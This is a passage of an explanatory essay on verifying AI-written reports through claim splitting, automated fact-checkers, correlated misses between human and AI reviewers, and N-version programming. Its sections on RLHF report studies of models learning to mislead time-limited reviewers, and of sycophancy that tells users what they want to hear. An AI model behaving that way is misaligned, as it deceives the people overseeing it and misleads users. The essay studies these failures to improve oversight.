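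Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, explain such mixed results as a trade-off. Shorter claims are easier to judge, but splitting introduces its own mistakes. A weak checker should therefore benefit more than a strong one, which can already handle complicated sentences. Newer results are consistent with this. When Qian and colleagues split their claims more finely, accuracy with leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models fell by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

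Splitting an output into single facts can make it harder to decide which statements are checkable. In one test in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a model's balanced accuracy on this task (the average of its accuracy on checkable and uncheckable statements) was 78.0 percent for sentences and 68.2 percent for single facts.

Whether splitting helps may depend most on the evidence the checker sees with each claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 399 complex rumours from Twitter. People split the rumours with a model's help, judged each part, and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. A 14-billion-parameter model then judged the whole rumours. The table gives its macro-F1, a score that combines recall with precision (the share of its verdicts of a given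 kind that are right), averaged over true and false rumours.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with all the evidence | 0.587 |
| Parts with a model's verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with a model's verdicts, each with all the evidence | 0.434 |
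| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

The researchers got the best result by giving the model the correct verdict on every part, which is not realistic for everyday use. With a model's own verdicts, splitting the rumour improved the result by 0.03, less than the typical variation between runs. When the prompt repeated all the evidence after every part, using those verdicts made the result much worse. On a larger fact-checking collection without matched evidence, splitting lowered the score by 0.067.

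A technical report may be easier to trace to its sources than a rumour. The company has the log and the data file, so a program could link each figure to the rows that produced it. Doing this well would probably help the company more than splitting its claims more finely.

### Claims lost or changed by the splitter

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied seven splitting methods to the same 6,000 biographies. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and FActScore ranged from 24.1 to 35.3 percent.

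The range of scores overstates the problem because the lowest came from a method based on a grammatical parser, which often garbled the text, and 14 percent of its claims didn't follow from the original sentence. The other six methods all scored between 33.0 and 35.3 percent. Of those six, the methods that produced the fewest and the most claims both scored 33.0. Methods with similar averages may still expose different errors, and a check can't flag a claim that the splitter left out.

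*Peerify* (2026), which checks claims in peer reviews, used an extractor with an F1 of 0.707, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.915. The paper attributes the gap mostly to missed claims. Together with its reported precision of 0.889, the weaker extractor's F1 implies that it found only about 59 percent of the claims. If a checker then caught 70 percent of the wrong claims it received, it would catch about 41 percent of all the wrong claims.

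Researchers can easily overlook this loss because they usually measure a checker's recall on the claims it has extracted. *GANDR* (2026), a system for checking legal answers, flagged 87.5 percent of the claims that two human annotators thought needed attention. According to the paper, the true recall may be lower because the annotators only saw claims from the system's own list.

Other splitters lose much less. *VetScore* (2026) checked 120 splits of answers to veterinary questions by hand and found problems with 11, most of them minor, but no missing claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT split 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. ChatGPT produced more claims than people for 48 of the others and fewer for 18. A company could do a similar check on a few pages of its own reports before using a splitter on the rest.

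A splitter can also hide an error by correcting it in the claim it extracts. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a biography with a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty, which the splitter replaces with his correct date of birth. The checker approves the new claim, and the false statement stays in the biography. The same could happen with the pump report if the summary listed 38 pumps but the splitter wrote 41 in the claim to match the table.

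Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with its original sentence and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support. That would remove the corrected pump count from the list, but the original count would go unchecked. Splitting the sentence again would be safer for finding errors.

### Lost context and claims that resist shortening

A short claim can be hard to understand on its own, but adding context can introduce other facts to check. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) discusses the claim "He was a director", which contains too little information to check. Adding context might produce "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The checker may then reject the claim because of the decade, even if the original question was only whether Tarantino was a director.

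Their solution is to give the checker both versions of a claim and tell it to judge the short one, using the long one as context. Depending on how they restored the context, between 33.0 and 61.5 percent of the claims in the same biographies counted as supported. The highest score was still 59.2 percent after they filtered out duplicates, so repeated claims explain little of the increase. Because the verdicts are automatic, the results show how much the treatment of context matters but not which figure is most accurate.

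Some claims lose meaning when they are split into shorter ones. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a statement that the impeachment of the US president Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Confirming that Congress impeached Johnson wouldn't show that the impeachment set this precedent. Technical reports contain many such claims. Splitting "Pressure spikes cause most pump failures" into "there were pressure spikes" and "pumps failed" removes the causal claim, which is the part most likely to be wrong.

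VeriScore keeps the details each claim needs and leaves out opinions, advice and other unverifiable statements. In 360 comparisons between its lists of claims and SAFE's, raters preferred SAFE's only 26 times. More recent splitters are designed to preserve the connections between statements explicitly. For example, the procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) includes a step that restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison.

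Even a well-written claim can be hard to verify. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with web search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted only 2.8 percent, and were inconclusive for the rest. A check that flagged every unsupported claim would have flagged 144, of which the evidence contradicted only nine. The other 135 might also have been wrong, and an expert would have had to investigate them with little help from the checker.

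### Trivial claims

Splitting can also produce many claims that are hardly worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number", which SAFE extracted from one text. Such claims can distort a score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write biographies full of obvious statements, and its FActScore rose from 54.0 to 83.0 percent. Training it to repeat easy facts instead raised the score to 78.0 percent.

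Their filter, Core, gives each claim a weight of

w = −ln P(claim | obvious facts),

where the obvious facts are statements like "this person exists". A claim with a probability of 0.99 given those facts has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.0. Core then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. With the filter, the uninformative biographies scored 36.2 percent and the repetitive ones 21.9 percent, while normal biographies still scored 49.6 percent.

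Trivial claims can also make an error check look better. Suppose a check wrongly flags 14 of the 144 correct claims in the pump report, a false alarm rate of 10 percent. If a different splitter adds 150 trivial claims and the check passes them all, the false alarm rate falls to 5 percent, but the expert still has to read the same 14 false flags. Filtering saves time when a person has to read the claims. In the *DnDScore* tests, Core reduced the average list from 43.5 to 24.0 claims per biography.

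### Splitters that learn from the checker

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began training splitters instead of relying on hand-written prompts. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that different checkers work best with claims of different sizes. They define

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim),

so a claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0 and one with four facts has an atomicity of 2. One Llama checker with 7 billion parameters was most confident at an atomicity of 1, or two facts per claim, although the standard prompts aim for one.

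DyDecomp trains a small network to decide whether to split each claim again. The reward is the change in the checker's confidence, where confidence is the difference between the probabilities the checker gives to "true" and "false". Compared with earlier splitting prompts, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 in the study's data. But if the checker tends to be confidently wrong about certain claims, rewarding confidence could train the splitter to write claims in the form that misleads the checker.

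In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) instead reward the splitter when the checker reaches the right verdict. A second model also scores each claim against a list of requirements, such as keeping the necessary details. The table shows averages over six tests.

| Splitter | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.92 | 65.5% |
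| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.9% |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.8% |
| Trained by Magomere and colleagues | 8.14 | 71.8% |

The trained splitter scored highest, but only two points above the VeriScore prompt, which needs no training. The FActScore prompt produced nearly three times as many claims and did worse, so finer splitting isn't always better.

The tests also included long answers from Microsoft Copilot. On these, the FActScore and VeriScore prompts and a trained version of the VeriScore splitter had balanced accuracies of 50 to 52 percent, where guessing gives 50. On single sentences, the same three splitters reached 73 to 82 percent. The texts differed in subject and source as well as length, but the results still cast doubt on using such a method to decide whether a long report is fit to release.

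Other work tries to improve the claims directly. Huang trained a splitter with a reward for covering the original text, adding nothing to it and avoiding repetition. *CREDENCE* (2026) evaluates and repairs the output of any splitter. Such methods could reduce dropped and altered claims. However, the accuracy gains from learned splitting were measured with checkers of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Qian and colleagues' results suggest that a leading model used as the checker may gain little or even do worse.

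### What the verdicts add up to

Suppose a company runs a fairly good check on the 150 claims in the pump report. It catches each of the six errors with a probability of 70 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent of the correct claims. On average, it will produce

- 6 × 0.70 = 4.2 correct flags, and
- 144 × 0.10 = 14.4 false flags.

The expert would read about 19 claims instead of 150, and nearly a quarter of those 19 would be wrong. But if the check catches each error independently, the chance that it catches all six is 0.70⁶, or about 12 percent. It would need a recall of about 89 percent to have an even chance of catching all six, and more than 98 percent to have a 90 percent chance.

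The catches may not be independent. Several errors might depend on the same document, so a checker would tend to catch or miss them together, depending on whether it can read that document. In the extreme case, the check would catch all six errors 70 percent of the time and none the rest of the time, which still averages 4.2. A company that needs an error-free report would prefer this pattern, but one that mainly wants to avoid a report full of errors would not.

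A check is much less likely to catch every error in a longer report, even if it works equally well on every claim. With 600 claims and 24 errors, the same rates produce about 17 correct flags and 58 false ones. If the check catches each error independently, the chance of catching all 24 is about 0.02 percent.

How the company combines the verdicts matters too. *MiniCheck* and DyDecomp count a claim as true only if all its parts pass, which is logical when the verdicts are reliable. Applying the same rule to whole reports would reject almost all of them. If each correct claim had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a report with 150 correct claims would pass with a probability of 0.90^150, or about one in seven million.

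### Errors that don't belong to a single claim

These calculations assume that the check has some chance of catching each error, which isn't true for the pump report. A claim-by-claim check could catch the warranty, price and 412-day errors if it had the right evidence for each, and it could catch the wrong pump count by comparing it with the data file. But it would have no chance of catching the sensor outage or the time-zone bug.

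The report never mentions the outage, so there is no claim about it to check. The sentence "Failures fell by a third in the second year" agrees with the data file, because the file doesn't contain the failures that the sensors missed. FActScore has the same limitation, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. It measures how many of the stated facts are right, so a text can score well by stating fewer. A partial remedy is to check the report against a list of things that any such report should contain, such as a description of gaps in the data, though this only catches omissions of things on the list.

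A checker that sees one claim at a time can miss contradictions. If there were no data file, 38 pumps and 41 pumps would each look plausible. The checker would have to compare the claims with each other, and the report has 11,175 pairs of claims. A program could reduce this number by grouping claims about the same thing, but it would have to recognise that "the fleet" in one section and "pumps in service" in another mean the same thing. Qian and colleagues check for contradictions between the verdicts within an answer, but this step marks the claims concerned without changing the verdicts.

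An argument can also be invalid when every statement of fact in it is true. Even if type A pumps did average 412 days between failures, the report's conclusion that an annual service would prevent most failures wouldn't follow. If five pumps lasted 100, 200, 300, 600 and 860 days, the average would be 412, but three of the five would have failed within the first year. If a splitter separates the average from the conclusion, nobody is responsible for checking whether one follows from the other. The good split in the earlier table keeps them together, but the checker still needs to judge the reasoning as well as look up the number.

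A bug spread over many lines causes the same difficulty in code. A reviewer could split the pump script into functions and test each one, and all three functions involved in the time-zone bug would pass. To catch it, someone would have to write down what each function accepts and returns. If one function is specified to return UTC times and the next to accept local times, a program can detect the mismatch without analyzing the rest of the script. Splitting code into parts is therefore most useful when the connections between the parts are also checked.

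Formal proofs already work this way. When someone writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones, so an invalid inference fails even if its premise and conclusion are both true. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended, as with the mistranslated theorems described earlier.

For ordinary papers, a less strict approach is to assign an agent to each section but let every agent see the whole paper, as Google's Paper Assistant Tool does. The tool found more known errors than a single pass by the underlying model, but it also used more computation, which may explain some of the improvement. Because each agent sees the whole paper, it can notice that a theorem in section 5 needs an assumption that section 2 dropped.

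### Do people find more errors in a list of claims?

A list of claims might help human reviewers even if it doesn't help an automatic checker. Many people who searched the heart study for contradictions never looked properly at both of its first two tables, and developers were less likely to find one of the bugs when it appeared in the last file. A list would show reviewers every claim and could present the claims in a different order to each reviewer.

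*FactReview* (2026) provides some evidence that reviewers overlook claims. Participants listed the claims in research papers before seeing the output of the paper's AI system. The researchers combined the participants' lists with the system's and removed duplicates and invalid claims. The participants had found 68.3 percent of the claims in the combined list, and the system had found 88.1 percent. The list excludes claims that both missed, so the true figures may be lower.

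A reviewer can extract a claim and still miss an error in it. Participants marked as "unverified" 53.6 percent of the claims they had listed, and when they and FactReview had both extracted a claim, they agreed on its status only 61.5 percent of the time. FactReview covered 77.2 percent of the confirmed problems in the human reports, so a reviewer who relied on it alone would have missed nearly a quarter of them. But when it reported something that the human reports hadn't mentioned, participants accepted its judgement 84.6 percent of the time after checking the evidence.

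These results suggest that claim-level reports can add to what people find, but they don't isolate the effect of listing the claims. FactReview also supplies evidence and verdicts, and in some cases runs the paper's code. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether showing fact-checkers the parts of a claim would help them notice missing evidence or just give them more to think about. Settling this would require one group of reviewers to read a report normally and another to read the same report with a plain list of its claims and no verdicts.

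The comparison also has to count the time people spend on the list. *FactReview* does this well in its study of assisted reviewing, which compares three groups of 36 reviews, written without help, with OpenAI's Codex or with FactReview. The measured time starts when the reviewer opens the paper and includes reading the AI report and checking its evidence. The model calls for a FactReview report cost $3.20 per paper on average, and the total was $14.40 for papers on which the system completed an experiment.

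The time needed for claim-by-claim checking can be roughly estimated from the payments in the FActScore study. Min and colleagues paid annotators $4 per biography at $15 to $25 an hour, or about 10 to 16 minutes for an average of 34 facts. At that rate, 150 claims would take 42 to 71 minutes, less than the 109 minutes that untrained BMJ reviewers spent on a paper. But the annotators were checking simple facts against Wikipedia, and a single claim about why pumps fail could take an hour.

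A list may also narrow what reviewers look for. Developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly stayed on the lines it mentioned, and a reviewer with 150 items to check may likewise stop asking what the report left out. I would therefore have the expert read the report and write down any concerns before opening the list. In the pump example, the expert could then ask why the second year has so few failures, which no item on the list would prompt.

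## Why two checks can miss the same errors

An expert who reads the pump report before opening the check's list is not influenced by the check, but the two can still miss many of the same errors because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose the expert misses 60 percent of errors and the check misses 50 percent. If their misses were statistically independent, 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, of errors would get past both. The real figure can be much higher.

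### The chance of a joint miss

Let h be the chance that the human misses a particular error, and c the chance that the check misses it. Both numbers vary from error to error. If the human and the check work separately, the chance that both miss that error is h × c. Averaging over all the errors gives

P(both miss) = average of (h × c)

= (average of h) × (average of c) + Cov(h, c).

The second line is the definition of covariance. The covariance is positive if the human and the check tend to miss the same errors, and negative if the human tends to miss errors that the check tends to catch.

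The reasoning comes from research on running several versions of a program side by side so that a bug in one does less harm. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered programs that different people write separately from one specification. If θ is the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input, two randomly chosen programs will both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over inputs, this probability exceeds the square of the average θ by the variance of θ, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Two programs from the same pool of programmers should therefore fail together more often than if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never met.

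*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions written by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so the versions could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to two ways of finding faults in a single program, just as an expert and an automatic check are two ways of finding errors in one report.

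### A report with 100 errors

Suppose a very long report contains 100 errors. Half are easy, and the human misses 30 percent of these and the check 10 percent. The other half are hard, and both miss 90 percent. The average miss rates are 60 percent for the human and 50 percent for the check, so independence predicts 30 joint misses. The expected number is actually

50 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.5 + 40.5 = 42.

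The covariance is 0.12, which accounts for the 12 extra misses.

If the check instead misses 90 percent of the errors that are easy for the human and 10 percent of those that are hard, neither average changes, but the expected number of joint misses falls to 18.

| | Same errors hard for both | Misses unrelated | Errors hard for one are easy for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the human | 40 | 40 | 40 |
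| Found by the check | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| Missed by both | 42 | 30 | 18 |

As with the pump report, the two recall figures alone can't show which column applies.

In the first column, nearly all of the 42 remaining errors are hard. If the company pays for another reading by a similar expert, that expert will find only about five, a recall of 12 percent instead of the usual 40 percent. This expert is as careful as the first, but most of the errors such a reader could find are already gone.

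Running the check twice would leave 41 errors, one fewer than running it once and adding a human reviewer, because the check catches more of the easy errors and at least as many of the hard ones. This assumes that the second run has an independent chance of catching each error, which is false for the self-consistent errors described earlier. Still, it shows that adding a different kind of reviewer doesn't necessarily catch more errors than running the better reviewer again.

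### Estimating how many errors remain

The same problem can mislead a company that uses the overlap between two reviews to estimate how many errors it has missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For errors, the formula is

estimated total = (found by the human × found by the check) / found by both.

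In the first column, this gives 40 × 50 / 32, or about 62 errors. The two reviews found 58 different errors between them, so the company would conclude that about four remain, when there are actually 42 left.

The estimate fails because it measures the check's recall only on the errors that the human found. The check caught 32 of those 40 errors, or 80 percent, but 35 of the 40 were easy to find. Its recall over all 100 errors is only 50 percent. A large overlap may therefore mean only that both reviewers found the obvious mistakes.

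If the two checks tend to catch different errors, the estimate will be too high rather than too low. The third column shows this case, with an estimate of 40 × 50 / 8, or 250 errors. False alarms that the company mistakes for real errors would also inflate the estimate.

Sorting the errors by difficulty would solve the problem in principle. On average, the human finds 35 of the easy errors, the check finds 45, and they share 31.5, so the formula gives the correct total of 50. Each finds an average of five hard errors, and they share an average of 0.5, which also gives 50. But in about 60 percent of individual reports they would share no hard errors, and the company would be dividing by zero. It would also need to know which errors were hard, including ones that nobody had found.

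Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use the same relation in reverse. From the known number of tests, they calculate how many failures two programs would be expected to share by chance and compare this with the actual number. They analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately because tests differ in difficulty.

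### Do separately written programs fail independently?

The best-known test of independence used programs rather than reviewers. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, three fairly reliable programs could make one very reliable system. Engineers had already used pairs of separately written programs in aircraft and railway signalling when Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

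In one experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately but used the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

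Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while their individual failure rates would give about 126 such inputs if the failures were independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so sharing a classroom doesn't explain the result. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of all faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing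 may remove the unusual faults and leave "typical human misconceptions". *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* later models a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several former students rejected the conclusion. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise without proper development standards or adequate testing. In their own study of six programs, only one pair was identical among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. They took this as evidence that a more rigorous process would avoid the problem.

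In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes, and a vote then fails just as badly. The UCLA group had not published the failure data needed for a comparison. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had analysed 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

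I find the reply convincing on its narrow claim that independence failed for this problem. The experiment didn't show that using several versions is useless, and Knight and Leveson never said it did. How much the correlation matters elsewhere took longer to settle. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the issue debatable when they later compared their own data with NASA's in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments can't justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low.

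### The same experiment with AI agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial 200 tests. In a run of a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number was 115. Many programs, including some by different agents in different languages, made the same geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

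Correlated failures reduced the benefit of voting, but voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131.

Nogueira and colleagues used twelve models and 224 programming problems to measure how much of the benefit of majority voting is lost when programs' failures are not independent. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs came from a single model, the share fell below 30 percent.

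These results compare people with other people and models with other models. The two launch-interceptor experiments used the same specification, so they allow a rough comparison between people and AI agents. Both had trouble with geometry, but the best-described human mistakes involved angles and straight lines, while the main AI mistake involved circles. People and AI agents can therefore have difficulty with the same subject without missing the same errors.

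### Why a person and a model might share blind spots

Models learn largely from text that people wrote, which includes their misconceptions. The pump report's argument for an annual service, for example, confuses an average with a typical case, as many people do. If the model learned this mistake from them, the expert and the check could both approve the argument, and new samples might repeat it.

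Reviewers can share a misconception with the author as well as with each other. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several programs fail together. They suggest that test designers may overlook the same cases as programmers.

Standard phrasing could also lead both the expert and the consistency check to miss an error. If a false sentence is worded like the rest of an engineering report, the expert may have little reason to question it. A model tends to assign high probabilities to standard phrasing, which may lower the check's uncertainty score. This is a reasonable guess about the mechanism, but we can't infer from it how often it happens.

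Both checks may also miss errors that match the user's own beliefs. Models trained on human preferences can become sycophantic and tell users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can lead to such behaviour and warns that tuned models may reinforce users' misconceptions. If the company's engineer writes in the prompt that pressure spikes cause most failures, the model may look for evidence that they do. The engineer is then unlikely to question the result, and a consistency check may miss the error because every new sample starts from the same prompt.

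### Training that rewards unnoticed errors

Training on human approval could more directly produce errors that both checks miss, because it rewards errors that reviewers fail to notice. Over many rounds, this training would discourage noticeable errors more than unnoticeable ones.

The best-known test of this is the experiment mentioned earlier from Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and gave reviewers three minutes to judge an answer about a long story and ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often reviewers approved incorrect outputs.

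| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of reviewers' judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, model of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed correctness. The reward for programming was modeled on the reviewers, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests. After training, even wrong programs could pass all the tests reviewers wrote, and the programs were harder to read.

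Some of these changes could also defeat automatic checks. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, so a consistency check would have had fewer contradictions to detect. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

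In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the story results. They examined the code and found that the stories were cut so short during training that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, was never given the story. Since the model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could reward little except persuasiveness.

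Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with general user preferences, but supplied the full stories and used a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human reviewers. The training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, though the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

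*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique with a reply from the original researchers, shows that the two sides still disagree about what counts as realistic. Wen and colleagues say that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that people with limited time can't check long source texts either. The second point fairly describes some reviewers. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning these limits, and readers reasonably took the results as evidence about ordinary training.

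Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the original experiment can no longer establish how strong the effect is in a well-built system. The repeat suggests that when a model has the information to be right and the reward favours correct answers, it can be easier for the model to earn approval by being right than by misleading people.

### Why their misses might differ

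People and automatic checks also fail for different reasons. As earlier examples showed, a program can do the arithmetic that readers of the heart study skipped, and an expert can catch a warranty error that a model has learned. A tired person may miss an easy error on the last page, but their tiredness has no obvious effect on whether a program catches it.

Littlewood and colleagues present data from an experiment in which two methods had different strengths. Students learned to check railway signalling code either by reading it or by running it. The analysis included 27 students who read the code and 36 who ran it, and they examined two programs with eight planted faults each. Either method could detect any of the faults.

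| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of faults missed by a reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Average share missed by a tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Joint misses expected under independence | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Joint misses calculated for each fault, then averaged | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The covariance was slightly positive for the first program (0.004) and negative for the second (−0.038). In the second program, 94 percent of testers but only 15 percent of readers missed one fault, while 81 percent of readers and 28 percent of testers missed another. The type of fault explained part of the pattern, since readers were worse than testers at finding faults involving the labels for train routes and better at finding the rest. The researchers calculated the joint misses from the two groups' separate results, so the figures depend on a reader and a tester missing any given fault independently.

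The experiment shows that reviewers with similar average recall can differ greatly on particular faults. For the second program, one reader and one tester together would miss 17.9 percent of faults, while two readers would miss 25.3 percent and two testers 32.9 percent. With only 16 faults, the experiment can't show that negative covariance is common, and both methods relied on people.

Littlewood and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if two different methods would be equally effective when each is applied twice, applying each once is better than applying either twice. This is true even if their misses are positively correlated, so a company can benefit from variety without independent checks. But the second method needs to be about as good as the first, since a much weaker method can waste the effort however different it is.

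A company can choose a second check that catches what the first is likely to miss. The report omits the sensor outage, but a short program that only counts the readings for each month would reveal the four missing months.

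## Studies in which several reviewers examined the same errors

To find out whether people and automatic checks have trouble with the same errors, researchers must have both examine the same work. Three studies from 2026 compared people with AI reviewers on scientific papers or proposed changes to software projects. None of these comparisons started with a list of known errors, so they show what each reviewer wrote but not what each one missed.

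### People and AI reviewers on the same papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to judge human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the originals, which the journals had published. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to supplementary files and code. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms for correctness, importance and evidence.

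To measure overlap, the researchers counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same point about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 compared the criticisms, and the researchers used 164 hand-labelled pairs to correct for its mistakes. The table shows what share of one human reviewer's criticisms other reviewers also made.

| Other reviewer | Commented on the same part of the paper | Made the same criticism |
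|---|---|---|
| Another person | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

An AI reviewer repeated about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as another human reviewer did. About 26 percent of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists rated 82 percent of those correct.

The AI reviewers resembled each other much more than people did. When the researchers paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another, about 21 percent of the pairs matched for two AI reviewers and 3 percent for two people. These figures look low because most pairs concern unrelated points. If two people make eight criticisms each and share two, they share a quarter of their lists, but only 2 of the 64 pairs match, or 3 percent. Shorter lists raise the percentage. If two reviewers make four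 criticisms each and share one, they still share a quarter of their lists, but 6 percent of the pairs match. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, so list length explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

The scientists' comments suggest where each kind of reviewer is stronger. AI reviewers often read the submitted code, which one scientist admitted rarely doing because it takes too long. But the AI reviewers sometimes misjudged what is normal in a field or lost track of a long paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias in its data, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation.

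Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, compared where human reviewers and three AI systems commented on 70 papers submitted to AI conferences. They pooled each group's comments and matched them to paragraphs. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper drew comments from both groups, 9 only from people and 15 only from the AI systems. The overlap (the number of shared paragraphs divided by the number that either group commented on) averaged 0.230.

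Much of this difference is in what the reviewers chose to discuss. People wrote 39 percent of all the comments but 80 percent of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. The AI systems wrote most of the comments about experiments, claims and mathematics. A lack of novelty isn't an error, and a person who questions a paper's novelty may not have checked its equations.

### Different comments don't mean different misses

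Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. They found 139 proposed changes that included an AI-written instruction file and had both human and AI reviewers. In 109 of them (78 percent), a person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI reviewer missed.

The researchers didn't count how often the AI reviewers caught something that people missed. Reviewers on GitHub can usually see each other's comments, so a person has little reason to report a problem that an AI reviewer has already reported.

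Yang and colleagues then had three coding agents review such changes from scratch, with access to the whole project. People had raised 1,912 concerns about these changes, and the researchers had checked that the concerns were valid. Codex found 1.3 percent of them, Claude Code 3.2 percent and OpenCode 3.9 percent. In one case, a person had pointed out that a file referred to a folder that didn't exist, while OpenCode praised the file's description of the folders.

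Together the three agents found 6.9 percent of the concerns, slightly less than the 8.2 percent we would expect if they had found them independently. All three missed the same 93 percent. Yang and colleagues write that the agents miss largely different concerns, but only the few they caught differed. Many of the concerns were matters of judgement, such as whether a rule was worth having, which an outsider might also struggle with. Current agents may do much better on errors that they can check against evidence.

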